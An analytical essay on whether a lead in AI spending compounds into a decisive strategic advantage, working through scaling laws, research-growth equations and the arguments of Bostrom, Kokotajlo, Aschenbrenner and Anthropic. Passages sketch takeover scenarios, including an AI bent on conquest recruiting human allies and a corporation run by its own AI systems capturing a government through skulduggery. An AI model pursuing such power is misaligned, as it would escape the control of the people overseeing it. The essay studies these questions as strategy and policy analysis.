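# Does a lasting lead in AI investment grow into decisive strategic advantage?

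## The question and the argument for a compounding lead

A lead in AI investment is the margin by which one state or firm outspends its rivals on chips, electricity and research staff for AI. Such a lead can last for years. Some writers on AI strategy think a lasting lead compounds, because better AI helps its owner build still better AI, until no rival or group of rivals can resist the leader. The usual name for that position, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Other writers expect followers to copy the leader's work, or combine against it, long before the leader reaches it.

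The dispute began before most of the spending on AI. It now matters for policy because the American case for keeping advanced chips out of China rests partly on the belief that a lead in computing power will grow if the United States can maintain it.

### What the money buys

Much of the money goes on computing power, or compute, which in practice means specialised chips in very large data centres. AI developers use it to train models, run experiments and serve users. Training software adjusts a model's billions of internal numbers until the model gives good answers to a huge stock of examples. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, is a separate expense that recurs with every request. Experiments also need compute because researchers find out whether a new training method works mostly by trying it. A developer that owns more chips than a rival can therefore train a bigger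 model, serve more customers or test more ideas, though each chip can do only one of these jobs at a time.

The frontier is the most capable group of models at a given time. Advancing it has so far taken more and more compute. But the compute needed to match a past frontier model falls over time because researchers find more efficient methods, which is known as algorithmic progress. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, estimates that the compute needed for a given capability halves about every eight months. At that pace, a model that takes 80 units of compute to train today would take 40 in eight months, 20 in sixteen months and 10 in two years. A follower with one eighth of the leader's compute could then match today's best model in two years without using more compute, provided that it learns the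 new methods. The leader will also have had those two years to improve its own models.

For this reason, Egan expects AI capabilities at every level to spread over time. She also expects the country with the most compute to benefit from a self-reinforcing cycle that makes the gap harder and harder to close. These expectations are compatible because any given level of capability can spread quickly while the frontier advances just as quickly.

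### Three measures of a lead

An investment lead is a ratio of spending, such as 9 to 1. A capability lead is a difference in what the AI systems can do. A time lag is how long the follower takes to match a capability after the leader reaches it. People often treat these as interchangeable, which seriously weakens arguments about compounding, because one can stay constant while another grows or shrinks.

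Suppose the leader spends $90 billion a year and the follower $10 billion. If neither changes its budget, the ratio stays at 9 to 1, while the difference in their total spending grows by $80 billion each year. Assume, purely for illustration, that the money buys compute and that each ninefold increase in compute adds one step of capability. The leader is then one step ahead, and it stays one step ahead as long as both budgets grow at the same rate, whatever that rate is. The time lag, however, depends on the rate. The follower reaches the leader's present capability in four years if both budgets grow ninefold every four years, and in one year if they grow ninefold every year.

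The lag can also stand still while the gap in capability grows. Let both sides' capability double every year, with the follower one year behind:

| Year | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Gap | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | one year |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | one year |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 | one year |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 8 | one year |

The follower is never more than a year behind, yet the gap in the fourth year is eight times the gap in the first. How much this matters to the follower depends on what the units measure. The widening gap matters a good deal if twice the capability means twice as many working drones, but it may matter very little if the units are points on a test. On a scale that counts doublings, the gap is the same every year.

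### What would make a lead decisive

*Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) opened an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter on decisive strategic advantage. A participant there summarizes Bostrom's definition as technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". A developer can have the best model in the world and still fall far short of that. Wealth isn't enough either, since a rich state may face several poorer ones acting together, or a single poor one with second-strike capability (nuclear forces that could survive an attack and retaliate).

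A country can also win a war without having a decisive strategic advantage. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) uses Elo ratings from chess to compare the strength of warring powers. A chess player with a 400-point edge wins about nine times in ten. Kokotajlo guesses that Germany in 1939 was some 400 points above Poland, and that the Axis powers in 1941 were some 300 points below the rest of the world combined. Germany defeated Poland but lost the wider war. For Bostrom's purposes, only the comparison with the rest of the world counts.

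Even so, past cases are hard to classify. In the 2014 discussion, one participant gave the examples of Cortés and Pizarro, who each brought down an empire with a few hundred men. Others replied that European diseases had contributed heavily to the conquests and that many local rebels had joined the Spanish. Kokotajlo, commenting some years later, thought this missed the point because an AI bent on conquest would also look for human allies.

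The definition concerns what the holder can do, so a state or firm might have a decisive advantage and never use it. Kokotajlo thinks a well-meaning project might prefer to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects.

### Five premises

The argument from a spending lead to a decisive advantage needs five premises.

1. More spending buys more capability. The leader's extra money has to yield better AI, and has to go on doing so after the easy gains have gone.
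2. Capability, or the income it earns, feeds back into faster progress. One route runs through research, where AI systems help to design their successors; if they speed up progress by improving the software alone, without more chips, the result is what forecasters call a software intelligence explosion. The other route runs through money, and researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have modelled how it might leave a follower unable to restore the balance.
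3. Followers cannot copy fast enough. New technology spreads from its first developer to rivals and users, a process that economists call diffusion. It travels by publication, by spies and by staff who change jobs. In AI it also travels by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one so as to copy part of its ability.
4. The gap converts into power that no rival can resist. Better software has to become better weapons, intelligence or production, on a scale that overcomes armies, alliances and nuclear deterrents.
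5. Rivals do not stop the process first. A state that sees itself falling behind for good has reasons to spend more, find allies, sabotage the leader's data centres or threaten war.

If all five premises hold for long enough, the leader ends up with a decisive strategic advantage. Showing that a spending lead could become decisive only requires describing one believable course of events in which the premises all hold at once, while showing that it must eventually become decisive requires ruling out every course of events in which any of them fails.

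The word "eventually" raises another problem, because a lead can grow every year without ever reaching a particular threshold. A lead that starts at 1 and gains 1/2 in the first year, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on will grow forever but never reach 2. If domination requires a lead of 2, or if the threshold itself rises because rivals are arming, waiting doesn't help the leader. The feedback therefore has to be strong enough to keep the growth from dying away.

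The premises are also not independent, which is why so much of the debate is about speed. Very fast feedback would leave followers less time to copy and rivals less time to react, so anyone who accepts a strong form of the second premise will find the others more plausible.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the "must" version, which it calls the dominance doctrine, as one of three outlooks common among experts. According to this doctrine, AI systems will at some point do most or all of the work of AI research, so the supply of human experts will no longer limit progress. If chips or energy become the limit instead, AI will speed up the design and production of better chips. The pace of progress will then depend only on how good the best available AI is at research, and from then on any gap between the leader and the others "could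 only grow over time". Even a small lead at that point would let the leader develop new weapons and then shut down every other AI programme, by threat or by force.

This argument mixes two measures of a lead, the gap in capability and the lag in time. If two developers' AIs improve themselves at the same exponential rate, the capability gap widens but the time lag stays constant, as in the table. The follower falls further behind in time only if the leader has another advantage, such as a larger stock of chips or a secret the follower can't discover. If the leader sells access to its models, the follower can also use them in its own research.

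### The sudden version and the gradual one

Bostrom's own claim was more modest. It depends on the speed of the takeoff, his word for the passage from AI at the human level to AI far above it. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly have finished before the next one begins. If it lasts decades, many projects go through it side by side and none gets overwhelmingly far ahead. For a case in between, suppose the takeoff lasts a year and the front-runner is six months ahead of the next project. For the first nine months, people do most of the work of improving the system. After that point, which Bostrom calls the crossover, the system does most of that work itself, and it reaches superintelligence three months later. When the front-runner gets there, the follower is in its sixth month, still three months short of the crossover. The lag is still six months, but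 it now separates a superintelligence from a system not very far above human ability.

Bostrom thought a front-runner might not pull out of reach, because followers can copy it, though a follower that falls too far behind may no longer understand what it is trying to copy. In six military and space technologies of the twentieth century, from the fission bomb to the multiple-warhead missile, he found that the runner-up was between one month and five years behind. With a lead of that length, a project would finish a takeoff lasting weeks before its nearest rival began one, but not a takeoff lasting decades.

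KatjaGrace noticed that in this story, most of the leading system's improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. This makes it rather hard to build up the lead that matters so much after the crossover.

A leading team's small size is another difficulty. Participants in the same discussion used an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One of them thought this too strong, since a project needn't own half the world economy if it can defeat a few well-chosen armies or steal faster than the world economy grows. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold gain would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and that a thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the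 world's militaries. He thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to lose their own to it. He allowed one exception. If AI research grew very suddenly from a small part of the economy to most of it, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent. A large state with a spending lead avoids much of this difficulty because it starts with a sizeable share of world output.

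Kokotajlo tried to make the argument without assuming a sudden jump. He started from Christiano's picture of a future "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster" and asked whether one project could still come out on top. He argued that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it was thirty years earlier. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and a fighter pilot facing planes thirty years older would be limited only by ammunition. If everything moved ten to a hundred times faster, a thirty-year lead would shrink to between four months and three years. Leads of that size are fairly common among technology projects. He estimated at least a 30 percent chance that a single project would gain the ability to take over.

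The scaling step is somewhat doubtful because it assumes that shipyards, armies and supply lines speed up along with research. An advance in software has to be turned into physical equipment before it can sink a fleet.

Critics usually attacked a different step. They said that to overtake the world, a project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. The economist Robin Hanson had raised this objection to Bostrom's book, asking what could give one small team such an edge when everyone else is trying to innovate too. Kokotajlo replied with a toy model in which each project can use its own secret discoveries and everything that anyone publishes. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose nine projects each make 10 discoveries a year and publish half of them, while the leader makes 12 and publishes none. Each of the nine can use 50 new discoveries a year, the 45 public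 ones and its own 5 secret ones, while the leader can use 57. The leader therefore moves 7 discoveries further ahead of each rival every year, even though the rest of the world makes 90 discoveries to its 12.

This argument works only if the leader can afford to hoard its research and can keep it secret. Kokotajlo observed that investors tolerate years of losses; DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was then losing about a billion dollars a year. He expected leaks and spying to become only a little more frequent while research sped up tenfold or more, and he noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still took four more years to build a bomb. He also thought the followers would find coalitions to share AI research harder to form than trade embargoes, because such research depends on a few gifted people talking face to face.

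Christiano was not persuaded about companies, but he agreed that a major world power might pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war with ease. Kokotajlo answered in 2021 that he imagined a corporation taking over the United States government from inside rather than fighting a war against it. It would use lobbying, activism and some skulduggery, and its own AI systems would probably already be in charge of the corporation.

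Within a few months of writing the essay, Kokotajlo also found a mistake in it that none of his critics had caught. "My original argument was wrong," he wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). He had confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time. A lead of 30 ideas is worth three years if a follower finds ten ideas a year, but less than four months once everyone finds a hundred a year. The leader then needs 300 secret ideas to stay three years ahead. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that speed up one after the other on the ramp to a motorway. The distance between them grows, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. That is the good case for the leader, in which nobody shares anything. If nine tenths of the leader's new ideas come from public research, which acts like a strong wind pushing both cars, the lead in distance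 grows slightly and the lead in time shrinks dramatically. He concluded that holding a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century.

For an argument about spending, the correction is more useful than the original essay, because the essay's cars are identical and a spending lead gives the front car a bigger engine. Kokotajlo still thought that a single corporation doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff would probably have enough for a decisive strategic advantage. A state that outspends its one serious rival 9 to 1 might do far more than 30 percent, if discoveries rise with spending and if it can keep them to itself, but both are big assumptions. It is also unclear whether power comes from a lead in time or a lead in ideas. When a reader asked whether domination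 shouldn't depend on the lead in ideas, regardless of the lead in time, Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and called his model a bit janky.

### Leads of months, and leads of two years

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the argument to a much wider public in 2024 with his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that once AI systems do the research, decades of progress in weapons could take place in a few years, so a short lead in time would become a long lead in military technology. He points to the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with equipment twenty or thirty years ahead beat one of the world's largest armies in a hundred hours of ground fighting. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence would give as great an advantage. If AI progress turns explosive, even a lead of months might be enough. Amadori and colleagues quote his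 reason, which is that months could separate "roughly human-level AI systems and substantially superhuman AI systems". This is Bostrom's middle case with states in place of projects, but Aschenbrenner goes further than Bostrom's scenario in expecting the advantage to hold even against nuclear deterrents.

The Gulf War is weaker evidence here than he suggests. It shows what a technological gap can do on a battlefield, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons and no great power fought on its side. A decisive strategic advantage has to hold even against opponents that have both.

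Aschenbrenner is also far from sure who would hold the lead. He thinks China is a formidable competitor that could build power stations and data centres faster than the United States and steal the algorithms it needs. On his account, followers can copy fast enough at present, and American laboratories would have to secure their secrets to stop them. If the laboratories succeeded, he would have Washington use a clear lead to offer its adversaries a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for a non-proliferation regime.

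Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper the American AI developer published in May 2026, states the compounding claim most plainly. It argues that more compute lets a laboratory run more experiments, which produce better algorithms, which in turn get more out of every chip. Anthropic expects this loop to tighten as AI models take over more of the research. It writes that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage", and that the country with both can expect to stay ahead for a long time. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories whose chip supply it wants governments to restrict, so it has a commercial interest in being believed. In an earlier pitch to investors, which Amadori and colleagues cite, Anthropic made a bolder claim on its own behalf, predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles.

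The 2026 paper describes two possible worlds in 2028. In the first, the United States has tightened its export controls, cut off smuggled chips and remote access to foreign data centres, and stopped large-scale distillation of American models. American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing because better AI attracts allies, customers and scientists who strengthen it. In the second, the United States has done none of this. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains an advantage in some areas by adopting slightly weaker AI faster in its economy and armed forces and selling it cheaply abroad. Anthropic treats adoption at home, distribution abroad and the ability to keep a society stable through the change as separate fronts of the competition. It ranks model quality first, but grants that a country could lead on quality and lose its advantage on the other fronts.

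Anthropic and Aschenbrenner have similar views on how AI progress feeds on itself, but they disagree about what a lead would bring. Anthropic describes an ongoing contest for advantage, and objects to the word "race" because a race has a finish line. It argues that a lead of one to two years would give democracies room to set rules and bargain over safety from a position of strength, but never says that such a lead ends in world domination. Aschenbrenner expects a lead of about the same length to bring complete military dominance. The value of a given lead depends on weapons, deterrents and the pace of progress at the time, so it can't be determined from the compounding of compute alone.

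Anthropic does not treat the compounding as automatic either. It puts the American lead over China at at least several months, despite a much larger advantage in chips, and blames smuggling, offshore data centres and distillation for keeping the gap that small. In effect, it concedes that followers have so far copied fast enough to stay close. Its prediction of a durable lead assumes that governments close those routes.

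## Diminishing returns: what a constant spending advantage buys

Suppose followers could copy nothing and AI did not help develop better AI. A leader that outspent its rival 9 to 1 could then rely only on its money. That money would pay for training and research, which both have diminishing returns.

### What extra compute does in training

While a language model trains, its developers track how badly it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Engineers call this error the loss. It falls along a remarkably regular curve as compute grows, and the formula for the curve is a scaling law:

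L = E + aC^(-b)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the error that remains however much compute the developer uses, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The constants a and b come from fitting the curve to many training runs. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses 1.7 for E, 1070 for a and 0.155 for b, and measures compute in arithmetic operations. Because the exponent b is so small, ten times the compute removes only about 30 percent of the avoidable error, which is the part of the loss above 1.7.

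In the table below, the leader always has ten times the follower's compute, and both amounts grow a hundredfold from one row to the next.

| Leader's compute | Follower's compute | Leader's error | Follower's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 10^21 | 2.116 | 2.295 | 0.179 |
| 10^24 | 10^23 | 1.904 | 1.991 | 0.087 |
| 10^26 | 10^25 | 1.800 | 1.843 | 0.043 |
| 10^28 | 10^27 | 1.749 | 1.770 | 0.021 |

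The follower's avoidable error is 43 percent larger than the leader's in every row, but the absolute difference roughly halves from one row to the next because both sides are approaching the same minimum error.

Gundlach and his co-authors at MIT give their leader a far bigger advantage than that. Leader and follower both start with a training budget of $1,000. The leader's budget grows about 3.6-fold every year, while the follower, whose models they call "meek", never gets more. Each year, better chips give both of them 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better algorithms make each unit of compute 2.8 times as effective. The follower's effective compute therefore grows about fourfold a year and the leader's about fourteenfold. The gap in error between their models starts at zero, widens for a little over three years and then steadily narrows. After ten years the leader is spending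 more than 300,000 times as much as the follower, but on these numbers the gap is less than half its peak.

The timing depends heavily on the exponent. With an older scaling law, whose exponent is only 0.057, the gap peaks after about ten years. Gundlach and colleagues also converted the errors into scores on a multiple-choice exam that developers often use to compare models, and again found a small gap, then a large one, then convergence. Their evidence from real models was mixed. The best cheap models had drawn close to the best models at any price, but when the researchers sorted models by size, the gap seemed to stay constant or even grow.

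This follower is not really on its own, because it gets the 2.8-fold yearly gain from algorithms free, which is already a kind of copying. If it had only the better chips, the same formula would give a peak gap almost three times as high, and the gap would take about 22 years from the start to fall to half its peak. Even shared algorithms may help the leader more. *Meek Models* treats them as equally useful at every scale, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that developers at the frontier of compute have had efficiency gains of tens of thousands-fold, while smaller developers have gained at a rate much closer to that of hardware improvement. That would delay convergence but not prevent it, because any lasting growth in the follower's effective compute brings it closer to the floor.

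### Small errors and long tasks

People value a model for what it can do, and a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in ability. Gundlach and colleagues raise this problem themselves. A model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict tokens that involve it, but those tokens are so rare in a large body of text that learning the rules barely lowers the loss. Developers also train models by trial and reward, or on text written by other models. Such models may learn skills that human writing does not contain, so the floor in the scaling law may not limit them.

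*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) expresses the objection as a formula. Suppose that a model gets each step of a task right with probability p and that a single mistake ruins the task. The longest task it can finish with a success rate of s then has ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At a success rate of one half, raising the model's accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 percent makes that task about ten times as long, from 69 steps to 693.

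Sinha and colleagues tested this on a deliberately simple task. They gave each model a list of five-letter words with a number beside each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. The larger ones stayed accurate for many more turns, though even the best of them fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15. The formula proved too simple because accuracy per step fell when models saw their own earlier mistakes. Models that reasoned in writing before they answered did not have this problem. The best of those in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one turn, against 432 for the next best.

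The objection is a good one, but it changes the picture less than it may seem. Assume that a model's error per step is proportional to the avoidable part of its loss. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute then makes 43 percent more mistakes per step, so it can finish tasks about 70 percent as long. The follower handles seven-hour tasks when the leader handles ten-hour ones, and reaches seven hundred hours when the leader reaches a thousand. The difference grows from 3 hours to 300, but the ratio stays the same. Although the 70 percent is only an illustration, there is some evidence for a constant ratio. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compared models of different sizes within two open families and found that task length rose roughly as a power of training compute, with some levelling off at the top. Under a power law, a fixed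 ratio of compute gives a fixed ratio of task lengths.

The MIT group returned to the problem in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which proves that leader and follower converge on any measure that has a ceiling, such as a percentage score, even if the leader's compute grows at a faster rate forever. On a measure with no ceiling, they converge only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Almost no measure grows that slowly, since going from 10^20 to 10^40 operations adds only 0.7 to this double logarithm. A leader with a constant 9 to 1 advantage is in a weaker position than the leader in the paper, because its compute grows no faster than the follower's. It keeps a constant gap on a measure that rises with the logarithm of compute, and the gap closes on any measure that rises more slowly.

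The same ability can often be measured both with and without a ceiling. A chess engine's share of wins against human champions can't exceed 100 percent, and a cheap phone now reaches that ceiling, so a supercomputer adds nothing. Against other engines, extra strength may keep mattering for many more orders of magnitude of compute. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that export controls on chips only delay the follower where an ability has a ceiling, or where the harm is done once a model passes some fixed threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through a dangerous biological procedure. Where performance has no limit, the controls can preserve a lasting gap. If only the best system is rewarded, as with a government contract for a single supplier, even a tiny gap is valuable.

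With equal algorithms, a 9 to 1 lead in training compute would be worth roughly 14 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method behind the index, models the score as a straight line in the logarithm of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts the slope at about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in compute, which gives about 14 points for a ninefold increase. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. A developer that kept a 9 to 1 lead would therefore stay ahead by slightly less than the gap between those two models.

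### The research equation

Research looks like a better candidate for compounding, since a discovery goes on paying after the researchers have made it and may lead to others. Growth economists describe the process with one equation:

dA/dt = cR^λA^φ

A is software efficiency. If A doubles, a given capability takes half as much compute. R is the research input, which for AI means staff and compute for experiments, and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much more a developer discovers when it adds research input at a given moment. It equals 1 if doubling the input doubles the discoveries, and it is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect the next one. It is positive if existing knowledge makes researchers more productive, and negative if they have used up the easy ideas and the remaining ones take more effort.

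Growth models of the early 1990s set φ at 1. A fixed number of researchers then produces a fixed percentage of growth every year, and a country that doubles the number grows faster permanently. Charles Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts this. The United States had multiplied its research scientists and engineers about fivefold since the early 1950s, but its growth had not sped up. Jones instead let φ be less than 1, so that extra research raises the level an economy reaches but not its long-run rate of growth. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, shows this in a short survey of such models.

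In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues found the same pattern everywhere they looked, in particular industries, products and firms. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Keeping up the doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

That figure gives a rough value for φ. Dividing the research equation by A gives the percentage growth of efficiency, cR^λA^(φ-1). Over some forty years, chip density doubled about twenty times, a millionfold increase. The percentage growth stayed the same while research grew 18-fold, so 18^λ must equal 1,000,000^(1-φ). If λ is 1, φ is about 0.8. So even in the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, earlier discoveries made researchers more productive, but not by enough to sustain the percentage growth without more researchers.

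Not everyone accepts that ideas are getting harder to find. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists three rival explanations of the evidence: ideas may be getting cheaper to produce, the measurements may be wrong, or new work may have become less disruptive without becoming less efficient. Some growth theorists have suggested that a larger economy spreads its researchers over more products, so each product gets no more researchers than before. This would explain national figures without a fall in φ. It is less convincing for chip density, because the researchers were all working on the same quantity.

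For AI software, the best evidence is about the ratio λ/(1-φ), not either exponent alone. This ratio, the returns to research, is usually written r and is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year while research input has also roughly tripled, which would make r about 1. This figure is uncertain because estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, and developers publish little about their research spending. But earlier studies of software also put φ below 1, leaving aside any help that researchers get from AI.

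### Why the lag stops growing

Suppose both sides increase their research input R at the same rate g, and the leader's input is always k times the follower's. Efficiency A grows at the percentage rate cR^λA^(φ-1), so rising input speeds up progress and, if φ is below 1, rising efficiency slows it down. The two effects cancel when efficiency grows at the rate λg/(1-φ). From then on, each side's efficiency is proportional to its input raised to the power λ/(1-φ), so the leader's efficiency stays at k^(λ/(1-φ)) times the follower's.

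The follower is ln(k)/g years behind the leader. Its input today equals the leader's input that many years ago, so its efficiency today equals the leader's efficiency then. The lag does not depend on λ or φ.

If a leader outspends a follower 9 to 1 and both budgets triple every year, the follower spends now what the leader spent two years ago. The lag stays at two years for as long as the budgets keep tripling. The ratio of their efficiencies depends on the exponents. With λ at 0.5 and φ at -0.5, it is the cube root of 9, or about 2.1. If λ/(1-φ) is 1, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, it is 9. In either case, the ratio equals the factor by which the leader's efficiency grows in two years.

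A bigger training budget does not add to the lag. If the leader has nine times the follower's training compute and software nine times as efficient, its effective compute is 81 times the follower's, but the follower still reaches that level two years later.

A new lead takes time to settle, and during that time it can easily pass for a compounding one. Suppose that two rivals are level until one of them suddenly raises its research input to nine times the other's. With inputs tripling yearly, λ at 0.5 and φ at -0.5, the lead develops like this:

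| Years since the increase | Ratio of efficiencies | Time lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.02 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 2.08 | 2.0 |

By the third year the lead has almost finished growing, though an observer who had seen it grow every year might expect it to continue. Whitfill and colleagues think that in AI the adjustment has a half-life of months, because the inputs have been growing so fast.

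The lag is short because inputs are growing quickly. If they grew by only 20 percent a year, a 9 to 1 lead would put the leader twelve years ahead. At the pace of chip research, where inputs took about forty years to grow 18-fold, it would put the leader thirty years ahead. If budgets stopped growing, the follower in the example would need three years to match one year of the leader's research, so its lag would grow by two years every year. The efficiency ratio would stay at 2.1, because progress would slow as the lag lengthened. No company can triple its budget forever, and in the OpenAI projections that Whitfill and colleagues used, growth in the company's compute slows from about 2028. After such a slowdown, a follower's lag could grow by many years while the efficiency ratio stayed the same.

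### What changes when φ reaches 1

At φ = 1, past discoveries help enough to cancel the slowdown, so a constant budget produces a constant percentage growth rate and a bigger budget produces a higher one. A spending lead therefore compounds, even if AI doesn't help and the ratio of budgets stays the same. With λ at 0.5, a leader that spends nine times as much as the follower improves at three times the rate. If the follower's efficiency doubles every year, the leader's rises eightfold. If both start at 1, after three years the follower is at 8 and the leader is at 512, a ratio of 64, and the follower needs six more years to reach 512. After six years the ratio is 4,096 and the follower is twelve years behind.

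If the budgets also grow at the rate g, progress accelerates and the efficiency ratio widens even faster. But the lag again settles at ln(k)/g, just as Kokotajlo's two cars stay three seconds apart.

The ratio has an upper limit for any φ below 1, but that limit can be high. If φ is 0.8, as chip research suggests, and λ is 1, a permanent 9 to 1 lead in research would eventually make the leader about 60,000 times as efficient as the follower. If φ were 0.99, the limit would be too large to constrain the leader in practice. The size of the leader's eventual advantage therefore depends heavily on how far φ is below 1, which researchers can't yet measure well for AI.

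### What remains of "must eventually"

With φ below 1 and a constant ratio of budgets, the leader's relative advantage approaches a fixed size. If a decisive strategic advantage requires less than that, the spending lead will be enough to reach it within a few years at the recent growth of AI budgets. Otherwise, the leader will never reach it at this spending ratio. The absolute gap may keep growing on measures without a ceiling, such as the difference in hours between the longest tasks each side's models can finish, but the rival's models will be improving in the same proportion.

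Anyone who thinks the lead must become decisive therefore has to explain why the conditions would change. The budget ratio could rise, for instance because better AI earns its owner more money to spend. Or AI could do enough of the research to have the same effect as raising φ to 1 or above.

Without either change, the leader still reaches each new capability first. If one such capability were a way to find every enemy submarine, and the follower lagged by two years, only the leader would have it for those two years. That might be enough to win a war, but the leader would have to act before the follower could find submarines too.

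## When AI does the research: whether the gap widens by itself

While people do the research, a laboratory can do more of it only by spending more, so a leader that always outspends its rival 9 to 1 ends up with a fixed advantage. AI systems that do research change this because they run on chips. If better software halves the compute each one needs, the same chips can run twice as many, and together they can improve the software again. The follower gets this feedback too, so it isn't obvious that the gap must widen.

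### The condition for runaway growth

Suppose that AI systems do all the work in the research equation, dA/dt = cR^λA^φ. Research input R is then the compute H that a developer gives its AI researchers, multiplied by software efficiency A, and the equation becomes:

dA/dt = cH^λA^(λ+φ)

Efficiency now grows at the percentage rate cH^λA^(λ+φ-1). With a fixed stock of chips, this rate rises as the software improves if λ + φ is above 1, and falls if it is below 1. For any φ below 1, λ + φ > 1 is the same condition as λ/(1-φ) > 1, so runaway growth requires the returns to research, r = λ/(1-φ), to be above 1. The extra AI researchers help make up for the growing difficulty of research, so past discoveries don't have to do so alone.

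Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The model starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second and third doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the three last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress accelerates. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second case the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers needed for each doubling.

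### A larger ratio with the same lag

Feedback can greatly widen the software gap even when r is below 1. Suppose a leader has nine times the follower's compute, λ is 0.5 and φ is 0.375, so r is 0.8. If people did the research, the leader's software would eventually be 9^0.8, or about 5.8, times as efficient as the follower's. When AI does the research, the exponent rises from r to r/(1-r), which is 4, and the ratio settles at 9^4, or about 6,600.

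In this example, both sides triple their compute every year, so the follower stays two years behind the leader. But the same lag leaves a much larger efficiency gap when AI does the research, because efficiency then grows 81-fold a year, compared with 2.4-fold when people do it.

| Returns to research (r) | Settled ratio, people do the research | Settled ratio, AI does the research | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|
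| 0.5 | 3 | 9 | 2 years |
| 0.8 | 5.8 | 6,561 | 2 years |
| 0.9 | 7.2 | 387 million | 2 years |
| 1.0 | 9 | no limit | 2 years |

Raising r from 0.8 to 0.9 makes the settled ratio 59,000 times as large, and nobody can measure r that precisely. The highest figures are also hard to take literally, because software can't keep getting thousands of times better every year without reaching a physical limit.

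The ratio may also take a very long time to settle. If both sides stop adding chips, r is still 0.8, and the follower's efficiency roughly doubles in the first year, the ratio approaches the same 6,600. But it reaches only about 16 after three years and 190 after ten. The feedback therefore helps a leader most when its stock of chips is also growing fast.

### A limit date

When r is above 1, the equation gives infinite efficiency on a finite date, even with a fixed stock of chips. In the accelerating version of the toy model, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take eight months in total. Real efficiency can't become infinite, and Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as software approaches physical limits. Before then, a short, constant lag can still produce a huge difference in efficiency. The table below compares a leader with an identical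 follower that starts one month later.

| Month | Leader's efficiency | Follower's efficiency | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 28 | 11 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 150 | 28 | 5.3 |
| 7.9 | 38,000 | 120 | 320 |
| 7.99 | 9.9 million | 146 | 67,000 |

The ratio between leader and follower grows without bound toward the end of the eighth month, but the follower reaches its own limit date a month later. If physical limits stop both sides at the same level, the ratio then falls back to 1. The leader has an enormous advantage for about a month, and would have to use it to stop the follower within that time.

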